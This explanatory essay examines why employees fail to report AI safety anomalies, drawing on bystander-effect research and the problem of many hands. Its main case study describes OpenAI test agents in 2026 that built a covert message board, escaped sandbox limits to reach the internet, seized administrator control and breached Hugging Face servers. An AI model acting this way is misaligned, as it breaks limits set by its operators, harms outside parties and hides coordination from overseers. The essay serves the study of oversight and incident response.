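# Incentives that make staff report and act on AI safety incidents

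## Why an anomaly that many people see may be reported by none

Companies that build artificial intelligence depend on their staff to notice when a system behaves strangely and to tell someone who can act. Airlines, hospitals and factories have depended on such reports for decades, and psychologists, philosophers and safety engineers have studied why people fail to make them. A warning sign that many people see can draw less response than one that a single person sees. Organisations try to prevent this with duties, legal protection, money, discipline and automatic rules, which shape what an employee stands to gain or lose by speaking up.

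In a hypothetical case, a company is testing an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can run commands and use other software without a person approving each step. The agent has been told to tidy a database. One night it requests an administrator's password from a neighbouring server, which the task does not require, and the server rejects the request. By noon the next day six people on four teams have seen the log entry, but none of them reports it. Two researchers think the agent was just exploring. A safety engineer, busy with another model, assumes the researchers are handling it. Two security engineers note that the server rejected the request. One of them is still uneasy, but she moves on to the next entry because her colleague has. A product manager would have to delay a launch to find out more, and he does not know whether he is allowed to.

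They saw an anomaly, meaning behaviour of an AI system, or a signal about it, that its operators did not expect and cannot yet explain. If the agent had obtained the password and entered a server that its operators had closed to it, the company would have had an AI safety incident, an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks a limit set for it, even if the public feels no effect. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. An event can be both an incident and a near miss, as when an agent breaks into a server but does no damage there. Whether the rejected request was itself a near miss depends on what the agent would have done with the password, which nobody investigated.

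Not everyone uses these definitions. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports on AI failures, whose editors also count an alleged "near harm" as an incident. Safety engineers make a distinction that is more useful for staff, between a loss and a hazard, which is a state of the system that can lead to a loss but has not yet done so. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that before many well-known industrial disasters, people inside the organisations knew of the hazards and did not act on them. An anomaly may be the first visible sign of a hazard, so a company that requires reports only of incidents will often learn of hazards too late to prevent a loss.

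### Four reasons for silence

The six people did not all keep quiet for the same reason, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for another.

The safety engineer expected someone else to act. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, in which people are less ready to act when others could act instead. Darley and Latané (1968) offered three explanations in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, which reports a laboratory experiment with a staged seizure. Onlookers share the duty to help, so it falls on no one person. They also share any later blame. And if they know of one another but cannot see what the others are doing, each can assume that someone is already helping and that a second helper would only interfere. That last condition fits four teams with separate inboxes fairly well. The obvious remedies are to assign the entry to a named person or to let everybody see that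 nobody has taken it up.

The safety engineer may still believe that the log entry matters, but the uneasy security engineer is starting to believe that it doesn't, because her colleague seemed calm. This is pluralistic ignorance, in which the members of a group systematically misjudge what the others think. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of the research, gives the example of a lecture in which confused students don't raise their hands for fear of asking something stupid. Each student assumes the others are silent because they understand, and concludes that he is the only one who is lost.

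The two conditions can call for opposite measures. Darley and Latané's subjects could not observe one another, whereas people misread each other's calm because they can see it. Suppose the company posts every odd log entry in a shared channel, marked as unclaimed. The safety engineer can no longer assume that the researchers are handling it. But forty colleagues have now visibly looked at the entry and said nothing, and to someone already in doubt, their silence suggests that it is harmless. Naming an owner does not solve this problem, because the owner sees the same silence. Conversation helps more. According to EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Bystander intervention and social psychology*, bystanders who talk to each other can work out what is happening, and the effect then disappears. That is probably too optimistic for an office, where people may have good reasons to hide their doubts.

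Some of those reasons are risks to the person reporting. The product manager would have put his launch date at risk over something that might be nothing. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School, speaking at a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), listed oppressive hierarchies, the fear of seeming incompetent and the fear of seeming negative among the barriers to speaking out about safety. Retaliation, which means punishing someone for reporting a concern, is a further threat behind these barriers. A person who holds back for such reasons may already know that the problem is real and that nobody else will raise it, so better information will not persuade him to report. Reporting has to become less risky for him, or he needs a benefit that offsets the risk.

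The product manager also did not know who could decide. Darley and Latané distinguished direct intervention from reporting to someone qualified. Reporting was easy in their laboratory because an assistant sat at the end of the corridor, but in a company there are many people a report could go to. Escalation, which means passing a concern to someone with the authority to decide on it, works only if such a person exists and staff know who it is. If a company has not settled its decision rights, which are the rules on who may pause, stop or restart an activity, teams may pass a report from one to another while the agent keeps running, even if someone made the report promptly and without fear.

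According to EBSCO, Latané and Darley later divided the path to action into five steps: a bystander must notice the event, interpret it as an emergency, accept responsibility, decide what to do and then do it. Failure at any step prevents help. Pluralistic ignorance interferes with interpreting the event, diffusion of responsibility with accepting responsibility, and unclear decision rights with deciding what to do. Fear can stop people at the last step. *Empowering bystanders*, which applies the model to bullying in universities, places fear of retaliation there. Reforms are therefore hard to measure, because a sensible reform that removes one obstacle may get staff only as far as the next and leave the number of reports unchanged.

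The model makes the process look more deliberate than it often is. Darley and Latané thought that most of their silent subjects were still undecided when the experiment ended and had never decided against helping. An engineer who plans to recheck the log entry after lunch is similarly undecided.

### Responsible beforehand, accountable afterwards

When harm does follow, investigators face a related difficulty, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The usual solutions were to assign responsibility by rank or to the whole group, but he thought both distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to examine each person by two tests, which he later explained in *Designing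 Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017). Under these tests, a person is responsible for an outcome insofar as her act or omission was one of its causes and she acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion, though ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent.

Each of the six people in the example could say that their own conduct made no difference, because the others would have produced the same result. Thompson argued against a version of this excuse. If it clears one person, it clears them all, and nobody is responsible. He counted an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient act. He conceded that this approach has limits, because after a large disaster, the combined individual faults that investigators can find may still seem small compared with the harm.

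Diffusion of responsibility is about what people do before a harm, and the problem of many hands is about whom others can fairly blame afterwards. The two reinforce each other. Employees who can foresee that no inquiry will trace a failure to them have little to lose by staying silent.

The word "responsible" obscures this difference in time. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish role-responsibility, the tasks and duties that come with a position, from liability to legal or moral sanction for something that has happened. They also give criteria for a well-assigned role: it should be clearly described to its holder, suit the context, be achievable with the support she has, and not conflict with her other duties. If the product manager must ship by Friday, he fails the last criterion and is the wrong person to decide whether a strange log entry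 should delay the shipment.

Thompson concluded from the same distinction that investigators should still look for individual faults in the past, but mainly so that the organisation can appoint particular people to watch over its structure and change it, or recommend changes, before the next failure. If these overseers neglect the task, everyone will know whom to blame, even if many people contributed to the disaster. He noted that this addresses the problem of many hands by adding more hands with more precise duties. Overseers should be independent, but they also need to know the organisation well, and much of that knowledge comes from long service and from friends inside it.

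A named owner, the one person who must answer for a given kind of anomaly, is a more modest version of Thompson's overseer. Naming one may achieve little by itself. Richards and colleagues examined 962 entries in the AI Incident Database and found that having an identifiable responsible party was not associated with greater accountability; many incidents at large technology companies drew few or no formal responses. Their evidence comes from press reports and concerns companies' dealings with the public, so it is at most a hint about what happens inside a firm. An owner may also give everyone else a better excuse to look away. The duty to pass an anomaly on therefore has to stay with whoever sees it, even when one person has the duty to resolve it.

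### Five layers

An organisation can influence what its staff do about an anomaly in five ways:

- Assigned duty: a named owner must answer for each kind of anomaly and has the decision rights to deal with it.
- Protection: people who report do not suffer for it, even, under what safety specialists call a just culture, when the honest error was their own.
- Reward: people who report or act receive money, promotion or recognition.
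- Sanction: people who conceal an anomaly, neglect a duty or retaliate against a colleague pay a price.
- Default: a rule settles what happens if nobody decides. Under a default to pause, an activity stops unless someone shows in time that it is safe to go on.

These measures affect motives in different ways. Most people who see something alarming already have their own reasons to speak, such as concern for those who might suffer, pride in their work, or the shame they would later feel if they kept quiet. Rewards and sanctions add an outside reason, which helps where a person's own motive is weak but risks crowding out, in which payment or punishment weakens the motive that was already there. Protection removes something that was holding people back but adds no motive, so it has no effect on an employee who does not care. An assigned duty can work through pride or enforcement, depending on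 the person and the manager. A default needs no motive from anyone at the moment of the anomaly, so it suits the engineer who is still wavering after lunch, but managers must be willing to leave it in force when it becomes inconvenient.

Rewards also depend on what an organisation counts. At the National Academies workshop, Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that rewarding workers for having no accidents can lead them to stop reporting accidents.

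Because each layer has gaps, an organisation may combine several in the hope that one covers what another misses. Safety engineers used to picture such defences as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through only if the holes line up. Kroll and colleagues criticise this picture for treating failure as random, when risk depends on how the whole system is built. The criticism also applies to incentives, because one cause can weaken every layer, which makes the number of layers a poor measure of safety. For example, pressure to launch by a certain date can leave the owner without time, make the promise of protection hard to believe, tie the bonus to the launch and tempt a manager to waive the default.

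### Why AI development is exposed

None of this is unique to AI. Kroll and colleagues reject the view that AI is so new that people must reinvent safety. They find familiar preconditions of disaster throughout the technology industry, including constant rush and a culture of "no bad news". But three features of AI development seem to make silence more likely, though the evidence is mostly argument and observation.

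Researchers train a model, safety staff test it, security staff protect the computers it runs on, and product teams release it to customers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that distributed responsibility can support effective checks where roles and powers to intervene are clear, but becomes a weakness where there are gaps between them. The agent's request for a password falls into such a gap because it concerns both the model's behaviour, which is a research matter, and a password, which is a security matter. The work is often split between companies too. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how a supplier's update to a base model can introduce new errors into a product without the seller's knowledge.

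*AI and the Diffusion of Responsibility*, a column in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, reports three common answers when organisations that use AI but don't develop it are asked who is responsible for the risk: there is a committee, the IT department says it is fine, and the staff are trustworthy. These are one columnist's impressions, but each answer points to somebody else. AI agents can show a similar pattern. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that agents working in teams tended to keep to their assigned tasks even when they noticed harm that they would have dealt with when working alone.

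Staff may also fail to report an AI system's odd behaviour because they do not know how to classify it. Porter and colleagues observe that systems based on machine learning reach goals without explicit instructions for doing so, which makes their outputs more uncertain than those of ordinary software. Staff therefore see many odd things, most of them harmless, and have no settled categories for the rest. A security team's form may have a box for an outside attacker, and an operations team's form may have one for a failed service. An agent that asks for a password it does not need fits neither, and an employee who cannot find the right box may well conclude that there is nothing to report. A rule that covers only explained and classified events will miss anomalies, which are by definition unexplained.

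Finally, companies use automated monitors to read logs that are too long for people. A monitor can catch what everyone would have overlooked, so it helps with noticing, which comes before any of the four reasons for silence. But it also gives each employee something else to rely on. David Bates of Harvard, speaking about medicine at the National Academies workshop, feared that people will oversee AI less closely as its accuracy improves. This is an expert's worry, not a measurement, but if he is right, a monitor that raises no alert could make the six people less likely to report. Those who expect someone else to act could leave the matter to the monitor, and those who look to others for a sign of trouble could take the missing alert as proof that there is none.

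## OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face breach, May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI staff had seen agents behave in similar ways in late May and late June, but the testing continued. Unlike the agent in the database example, these agents got past the limits set for them, and several groups of employees investigated their behavior.

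Most of the public evidence about those employees comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026, which deals mainly with the agents. In it, OpenAI names none of the people who saw the early signs, and says it is separately reviewing how staff respond when models misbehave in training and testing. The company also had legal reasons to choose its words carefully. According to WIRED, attorneys general from 15 states had asked it to preserve evidence about the hack, and Alabama's had issued a subpoena. The technical events are fairly well documented, but readers have to infer most of the staff's reasons.

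### Late May: a team sees the message board

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in isolated environments called sandboxes. The company ran its own copy of Artifactory, a commercial service for storing software packages, so that agents could install software in the sandboxes. On 12 May an agent could not find a file it needed, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, creating what OpenAI calls a message board.

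By 26 May some agents had reached the public internet from environments that OpenAI meant to be closed, partly by using information on the board. Around the same time, OpenAI says, an internal team observed an agent using the board and also saw "instances of disallowed internet access". OpenAI discloses nothing more about the sighting, including which team it was or whether anyone on the team told the security staff.

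The agents broke a limit set for them by going online, so this was already an AI safety incident as well as an anomaly, though the team may not have seen it that way. The description of the access as "disallowed" dates from August, and access rules varied by task, with some training environments open to the internet. In its blog summary of the findings, OpenAI says it also deliberately let agents delegate work and talk to each other in a fraction of its training and testing. Internet access and communication between agents were therefore both normal in some runs, and only someone who knew the settings of this run could tell that they were wrong here.

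The drawbacks of reporting depended on whether the team was running the training itself. If it was, its members could probably have stopped the run, but they would have disrupted their own work. If colleagues were running it, the team would have had to interrupt them over something that had not yet harmed anyone. Team members probably could not have foreseen any consequences for themselves if they stayed silent. OpenAI promised only after the breach to define which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate, which suggests that staying silent in May broke no clear rule.

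The sighting became public late. Fortune (2026) reported from the Black Hat security conference in early August that OpenAI executives had traced the board back to May. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, lists the team's observation among the important new facts in the material that followed three weeks later. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes from the observation that OpenAI "knew in late May". That conclusion goes too far, because some employees knew but there is no sign that anyone with authority over security did.

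### 27 June: an alert with an explanation

On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The test measures whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses, and OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to see the model's full ability. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted staff to a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which are open. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the test did not need to stop.

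The alert went to people whose job was to deal with it, and they investigated and reached a conclusion rather than leaving it to others. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but they may have found a port sweep less alarming in a hacking test than they would have on an office network. Tracing the alert to ExploitGym gave them an innocent explanation for most of what they saw. It did not explain why agents that were supposed to work alone were cooperating, or why agents were attacking the company's own package service, which was not one of their assigned targets.

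It is unclear who had the authority to stop the test. OpenAI writes that the on-call staff "advised", which leaves open whether they could have stopped it themselves or had to persuade its owners. They may also have lacked a quick way to stop it, since OpenAI said after the breach that it was building tools to let responders halt tests across the company "quickly and conclusively".

The on-call staff probably had more to lose by stopping the test than by letting it continue. Stopping it would have immediately interrupted other people's research, and these runs were large. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI systems, found that the ExploitGym experiments begun on 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents. If the alert had then turned out to be harmless, the on-call staff would have had to justify the lost time. Letting the test continue caused them no trouble that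 day. Any harm would come later, perhaps to someone outside the company, and the staff could say that they had investigated and found an explanation.

27 June was also a Saturday, and the two later alerts, on 5 and 19 July, came on Sundays. OpenAI does not link the timing to its staff's decisions, and staffing may have been as strong as on a weekday, but fewer colleagues are usually around at a weekend to give a second opinion on a strange finding.

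### 4 to 7 July: a repaired server

Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable. OpenAI's monitoring systems raised an alert on 5 July. WIRED pointed out that the company does not explain the delay. The responders now found an unauthorised user account and add-on programs that could run commands, which meant the agents had administrator control. They took the service offline that day, preserved its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. Over the two days OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found, and on 6 July it informed JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

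As a response to a hacked server, this was quick and fairly thorough. But OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at the time about the message board or what the agents' communication meant, although responders had identified the board nine days earlier. The information seems to have been lost between responders and their leaders, rather than between research and security as in the hypothetical company. OpenAI does not say whether the June responders recorded what they had found, or whether anyone working on the July outage read any such record.

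Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote on X in August, "We weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point," which WIRED quotes in connection with the events of 6 July. He added that the investigators' theory that day was "wildly different" from what OpenAI knows now. His "we" cannot include everyone who worked on security alerts, because the June responders had traced the board, but it may well be accurate for him and the other leaders. WIRED found it unclear why staff who knew about the board apparently did not tell the leaders. When WIRED asked, a spokesperson repeated the company's line about hindsight and said that work on coordination was continuing.

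This gap probably mattered most. On 8 July agents were back on the public internet and built a new message board in the repaired service the same day. OpenAI says these agents ran on an internal research model that it had trained while the first board and the unintended internet access were available. In *What Happened*, the blogger thezvi criticises the company for rebuilding the server and then continuing with the models that had trained using the board. Patching the software and restarting the tests was a reasonable decision for a leader who didn't know about the board, but knowing about it would have given them a reason to investigate the model as well as the server.

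The responders and their leaders clearly had enough authority to keep the tests off, because they could take a shared service away from the research teams. A longer pause would have delayed those teams' work, and once the service was patched, the leaders saw little reason to accept that delay. OpenAI describes the technical repairs made before the restart but does not mention any requirement to explain first why the agents had broken in, or say who approved the restart. If the default had been to stay paused, whoever wanted to resume would have had to justify it. Someone looking for an explanation of the agents' behaviour might then have found the June findings.

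### 8 to 20 July: discovery by way of another alert

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied private data and software. OpenAI did not notice. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported this early, citing people who had spoken to Reuters, and OpenAI's own chronology supports it. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, without naming a culprit. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

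OpenAI discovered its connection to the Hugging Face breach through an alert about something else. On 19 July a monitoring tool detected unusual activity around Artifactory, where agents were again attacking OpenAI's own systems. Responders began shutting down the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July, among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, they found Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and that OpenAI realised both companies were investigating the same attack.

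The alerts of 27 June and 19 July both led back to ExploitGym, but responders stopped the tests only after the second. Stopping them cannot have been much less disruptive in July than in June. The danger was far more obvious in July, because by then the agents were taking control of the cloud systems that ran OpenAI's research environment. Staff may also have had clearer authority by July, or a senior person may have stepped in. But the contrast suggests that responders' judgment of how serious the matter was held them back in June more than any inability to stop a test.

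Three outside researchers investigated part of this period, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. OpenAI let them work on its premises for a total of six days and shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts with them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), their report, is mainly about the agents. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face.

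Traffic on that scale is hard to miss for anyone who looks, so either nobody was looking or staff had no practical way to look. OpenAI's account supports this. The company already used automated monitors to read the reasoning that its models write out as they work, but it had concentrated them on internal coding and given less attention to research runs. It estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI is assessing its own new tool, however, and its estimate assumes that the people paged would have stopped the test. On 27 June, a tool did alert staff, who investigated and let the test continue.

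The investigation report by Wijk and colleagues neither confirms nor corrects OpenAI's account of how employees handled the May sighting and the June alert. Both came before the week of 7 to 13 July, the only period OpenAI asked to have analysed, according to Fortune. Wijk and colleagues confirm that they focused mostly on that week.

### Hindsight, categories and rules

OpenAI explains its slow response mainly by saying that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". This is partly fair, because staff in May could not have known which of many odd events would lead to a break-in. But responders already had the essential facts in June, when they had identified both the message board and the agents' use of Artifactory to move through the network. Hindsight could only show how important those facts were. Jake Williams of the security firm Hunter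 Strategy asked in WIRED why, if OpenAI had signals that agents were attacking Artifactory, it had not been monitoring these tests long before the breach.

A second explanation is that, as OpenAI says, agents can behave in new ways that do not fit the usual categories of safety or security incidents. This fits early July well. The responders followed their procedure for a hacked server, but the agents' cooperation was a matter for people who study model behaviour, and nobody seems to have brought them in. It fits May less well, since unauthorised internet access is a familiar category to any security team. Classification may still account for some of the silence in May, because people seldom escalate what they have already judged harmless.

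Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, offered a related reason in a blog post quoted in The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. He wrote that the breach showed the company had underestimated what its models could do in real attacks. An engineer who believes that an agent cannot get far has less reason to stop it. This would explain the June advice and the quick restart in July, but not why the leaders never heard about the board.

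Missing rules might explain why OpenAI did not act on the warnings. In its plan of action, OpenAI promises severity levels that trigger escalation, a more specific list of the teams that must take part in a response, and clearer rules on who can pause activity and approve a restart. These promises suggest that OpenAI had no adequate version of these measures before the breach, although it did have a general plan for AI safety incidents. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) interprets the whole affair this way. Still, a list of remedies is weak evidence of causes, because managers tend to fix every gap they find after an accident, including those that made no difference.

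OpenAI's own policy required it to pause development of models that reached a certain level of risk, and in July Fortune reported that AI safety experts thought the models involved might have reached it. Such a policy guides executives who are assessing a model's overall capabilities, but it is of little use to an engineer on weekend duty who has to decide whether a port sweep justifies stopping somebody else's test.

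### Warnings that did reach the top

None of these explanations covers the employees who raised concerns without success. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and according to the employees, the company added no security measures. Two employees also said that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months and that managers had dismissed them or acted too slowly.

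The employees spoke anonymously, but the reporters had seen the messages, which makes the account much stronger than hearsay. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. Both accounts can be true, since an executive may receive a report through such a channel and decide not to act on it. The employees said that Brockman and Stuckey were responsible for many day-to-day security decisions and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved.

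The executives' incentives worked against good reporting. Customers and competitors would have seen a delayed launch within weeks. Better monitoring might have prevented an incident, but nobody gets credit at the time for an incident that doesn't happen.

There is therefore good evidence that commercial pressure was one reason leaders did not act on a general warning. Its role in the decisions of June and July is less certain. The internal model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release, so no launch date depended directly on testing it. But the same July tests included GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and OpenAI resumed testing within two days of discovering a compromised service, which looks hasty. A team that believed it had fixed the fault might still have restarted as quickly without a deadline. There is no public evidence that anyone asked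 for the tests to stop in those weeks and was overruled because of a launch.

Pressure from management can also discourage staff from reporting. The six people in the hypothetical company had four reasons for not reporting, and the emails suggest a fifth, that reporting seems futile. An employee who has seen colleagues warn executives without effect may reasonably decide not to bother the next time, even if she doesn't fear punishment or expect someone else to act. It is not known whether anyone at OpenAI reasoned this way about the message board.

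Outsiders had similar trouble getting OpenAI's attention. Frenkel and colleagues report that researchers from the security company Hacktron told OpenAI in July how they had found a way into its systems. Stuckey wrote in a shared channel that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. In September Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, which studies security and privacy risks, reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats. His report stalled in the official programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly, and they responded at once. These cases suggest that OpenAI's response to a report could depend heavily on whom the sender knew, but they show little about how the company treated its own staff, because they concern software flaws reported by outside researchers.

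### How well diffusion of responsibility fits

The public record does not show that diffusion of responsibility, the effect Darley and Latané's experiment tested, explains this case, even if several groups saw the danger and none raised the alarm. Showing that would require evidence that some employee thought the board might need attention, knew or assumed that others could deal with it, and did less for that reason.

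The late-May team is the best candidate for a volunteer's dilemma, in which everybody is better off if one person takes the trouble to act, but each may leave it to someone else. Its members saw two worrying things, and the security leaders apparently did not hear of them. Each member may have thought that a colleague would write the report, or that whoever ran the package service must have noticed. But the security leaders would also have heard nothing if the team had considered the behaviour harmless, had not known whom to tell, or had told someone who failed to pass the message on.

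Diffusion of responsibility doesn't explain the June responders' behavior well, because they took responsibility and made a decision. At most, it could have happened afterwards. The responders may have assumed that the owners of ExploitGym would follow up on the message board, while the owners may have taken the on-call advice as proof that security had no objection. This is speculation, but anomalies commonly go without follow-up in this way. In July, the leaders could not have left the message board for one another to handle, because they did not know about it.

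On current evidence, misclassification is the best explanation of the June decision and the July restart. Vague escalation rules are the most likely reason the leaders knew so little. Commercial pressure probably explains why the earlier warnings about monitoring failed, and it may have made everyone less willing to interrupt a test. Diffusion of responsibility is still a possible explanation of what happened in late May.

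Most of the documents that could settle the matter are inside OpenAI. The May team's messages would show whether its members thought the board was a problem and whether they thought someone else was handling it. The June alert should have left a record of whom the on-call staff consulted, and the log of the July response might show whether anyone had opened that record. More could still come out. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) has since reported another episode that the company kept quiet about for weeks.

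## The bystander experiments and the arithmetic of waiting for someone else

Psychologists have staged emergencies since the 1960s to count who acts when others could, so more is known about how often people in general wait for someone else than about what happened among the OpenAI employees who saw the message board. Social scientists have also calculated how often a group of self-interested people would all stay silent. In both the experiments and the calculation, each person becomes less likely to act as the group grows. The results differ on whether the chance that at least one person acts also falls, and that chance matters more to a company that needs only one report.

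### The seizure and the smoke

Darley and Latané designed their seizure experiment after the New York Times reported that 38 New Yorkers had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in 1964 and done nothing. The report was badly wrong, so it can't be used to support the experiment's findings. According to Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior*, a teaching text, later researchers found no evidence of 38 passive witnesses, police records showed that some people had tried to call for help, and the Times called its own story flawed in 2016.

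The subjects were 72 psychology students in New York, most of them women. Each sat alone in a room and believed she was discussing the problems of student life with others over an intercom, but the other voices were all recordings. Only one microphone worked at a time, and the experimenter had said he would not be listening. One recorded speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer, choke and beg for help, until the intercom went dead after about two minutes. Darley and Latané varied the number of other people each subject thought could hear him, and timed how long she took to leave her room.

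Of the subjects who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the voice stopped. The figure fell to 62% with one other supposed listener and 31% with four. The average delay rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then to 166. Everyone who thought they were the only listener eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who thought four others could hear it. No subject who had not gone for help within three minutes did so before the experiment ended at six. The groups were small (the 31% is four people out of 13), so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the overall difference was too large to put down to chance.

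Darley and Latané also gave the subjects personality tests, including measures of alienation and social responsibility, and none of these predicted who would help quickly. This counts against treating silence as a character flaw that a company could avoid by hiring better people. The subjects also misjudged what had influenced them. Those in the larger groups said they had been aware of the other listeners but that this had not affected what they did. An investigator who asks employees whether they kept quiet because of their colleagues may likewise get a sincere but mistaken answer.

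A person having a seizure needs only one listener to act. If each of n listeners acts with probability P, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − P)^n. With the percentages above, this gives 85% for one listener, about 86% for two and about 84% for five. By the time the voice stopped, the size of a real group of five would have almost exactly offset each member's lower chance of acting. But the group would have been slower to help. Darley and Latané calculated that after 45 seconds a lone listener would have helped about half the time and a group of five not at all.

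In another experiment, the same two psychologists put people where they could see one another. According to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, subjects filled in a questionnaire in a small room, either alone or in groups of three, while white smoke came through a vent until it filled the room. Three-quarters of the people working alone reported the smoke, but someone reported it in only three of the eight groups. When two of the three people were accomplices told to ignore the smoke, one subject in ten reported it.

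If three people had each been as ready to act as a person alone, at least one would have reported the smoke in 98% of groups. The actual groups reported it much less often than a single person did. The usual interpretation is pluralistic ignorance, since each person could see two others calmly filling in a form. Company may also distract people from their surroundings, according to the textbook. If so, some of them were slow even to notice the smoke.

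### Whether anybody acts

The contrast between the intercom and the smoky room holds across many experiments. *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers* (Stalder, 2008) reanalysed an earlier review of more than 50 studies. In every type of study, each person was less likely to help in a larger group. But when bystanders knew of one another and could not see or talk to one another, the chance that at least one person helped was slightly higher in groups (89%) than for lone bystanders (82%), and it rose with group size. When they could see or talk to one another, the chance did not change with group size, and in a simple comparison, help was more likely from a lone bystander than from a group.

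Nearly all of this depends on estimates, because the separated groups in the review were imaginary, like the one on the intercom. Researchers calculated how a real group would have done from how single subjects behaved. Stalder also warns that the studies may have differed in ways other than whether people could see one another. However, he found the same rise in three later studies of requests for help sent by email or over the internet, two of which used real groups.

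Stalder's results suggest that diffusion of responsibility alone is often too weak to leave a victim without any help. When a whole group stays silent, it is more often because its members have misread the situation together. For a company, this means that an anomaly sent to six separate inboxes is more likely to be reported than one sent to a single inbox, even though each recipient is less likely to report it. If the same six people see it in a shared channel and take one another's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, they may be no more likely to report it than one person. Stalder speculates that knowing others are present also reminds people of what they ought to do. The study in which groups most outperformed lone individuals, by 43 percentage points, used members of social-service organisations, who presumably expected one another to help.

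The presence of bystanders has a modest average effect on whether an individual helps. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from over 7,700 participants and found g = −0.35, meaning that people with others present scored about a third of a standard deviation lower on helping than people alone. The effect was weaker when the situation was dangerous, when a perpetrator was present and when the bystanders were not strangers. It was also weaker when the other bystanders were real participants rather than accomplices who deliberately did nothing, so experiments that used accomplices probably exaggerate how much ordinary colleagues discourage each other from helping.

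Danger seems to weaken the bystander effect because it makes an emergency easy to recognise. Fischer's team showed subjects footage of a man becoming aggressive towards a woman, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. Some subjects watched alone, and others watched with an accomplice of the researchers who shrugged and didn't want to get involved. When the man was slight, 50% of those who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those with an accomplice. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites the 2011 review for the claim that the bystander effect does not hold at all in violent or dangerous emergencies, but in their own summary Fischer and colleagues write only that it shrinks.

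Staff who notice an AI anomaly have one advantage over most of these subjects, since they know their colleagues. But they are also at a disadvantage, because the bystander effect was strongest in situations that did not look dangerous, and most anomalies do not look dangerous at first. A rejected password request, for example, might be trivial, and it looks nothing like a large man attacking someone.

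Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, in *Would I be Helped?*, studied real emergencies instead of staged ones, using surveillance footage of 219 street conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. The conflicts ranged from heated arguments to serious violence. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander tried to calm things down or help the victim, for instance by standing between two men or pulling one away. On average, 16 bystanders were present and almost four intervened. Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would help by about 10%. The rate of intervention was similar in all three cities, although people in Cape Town feel much less safe.

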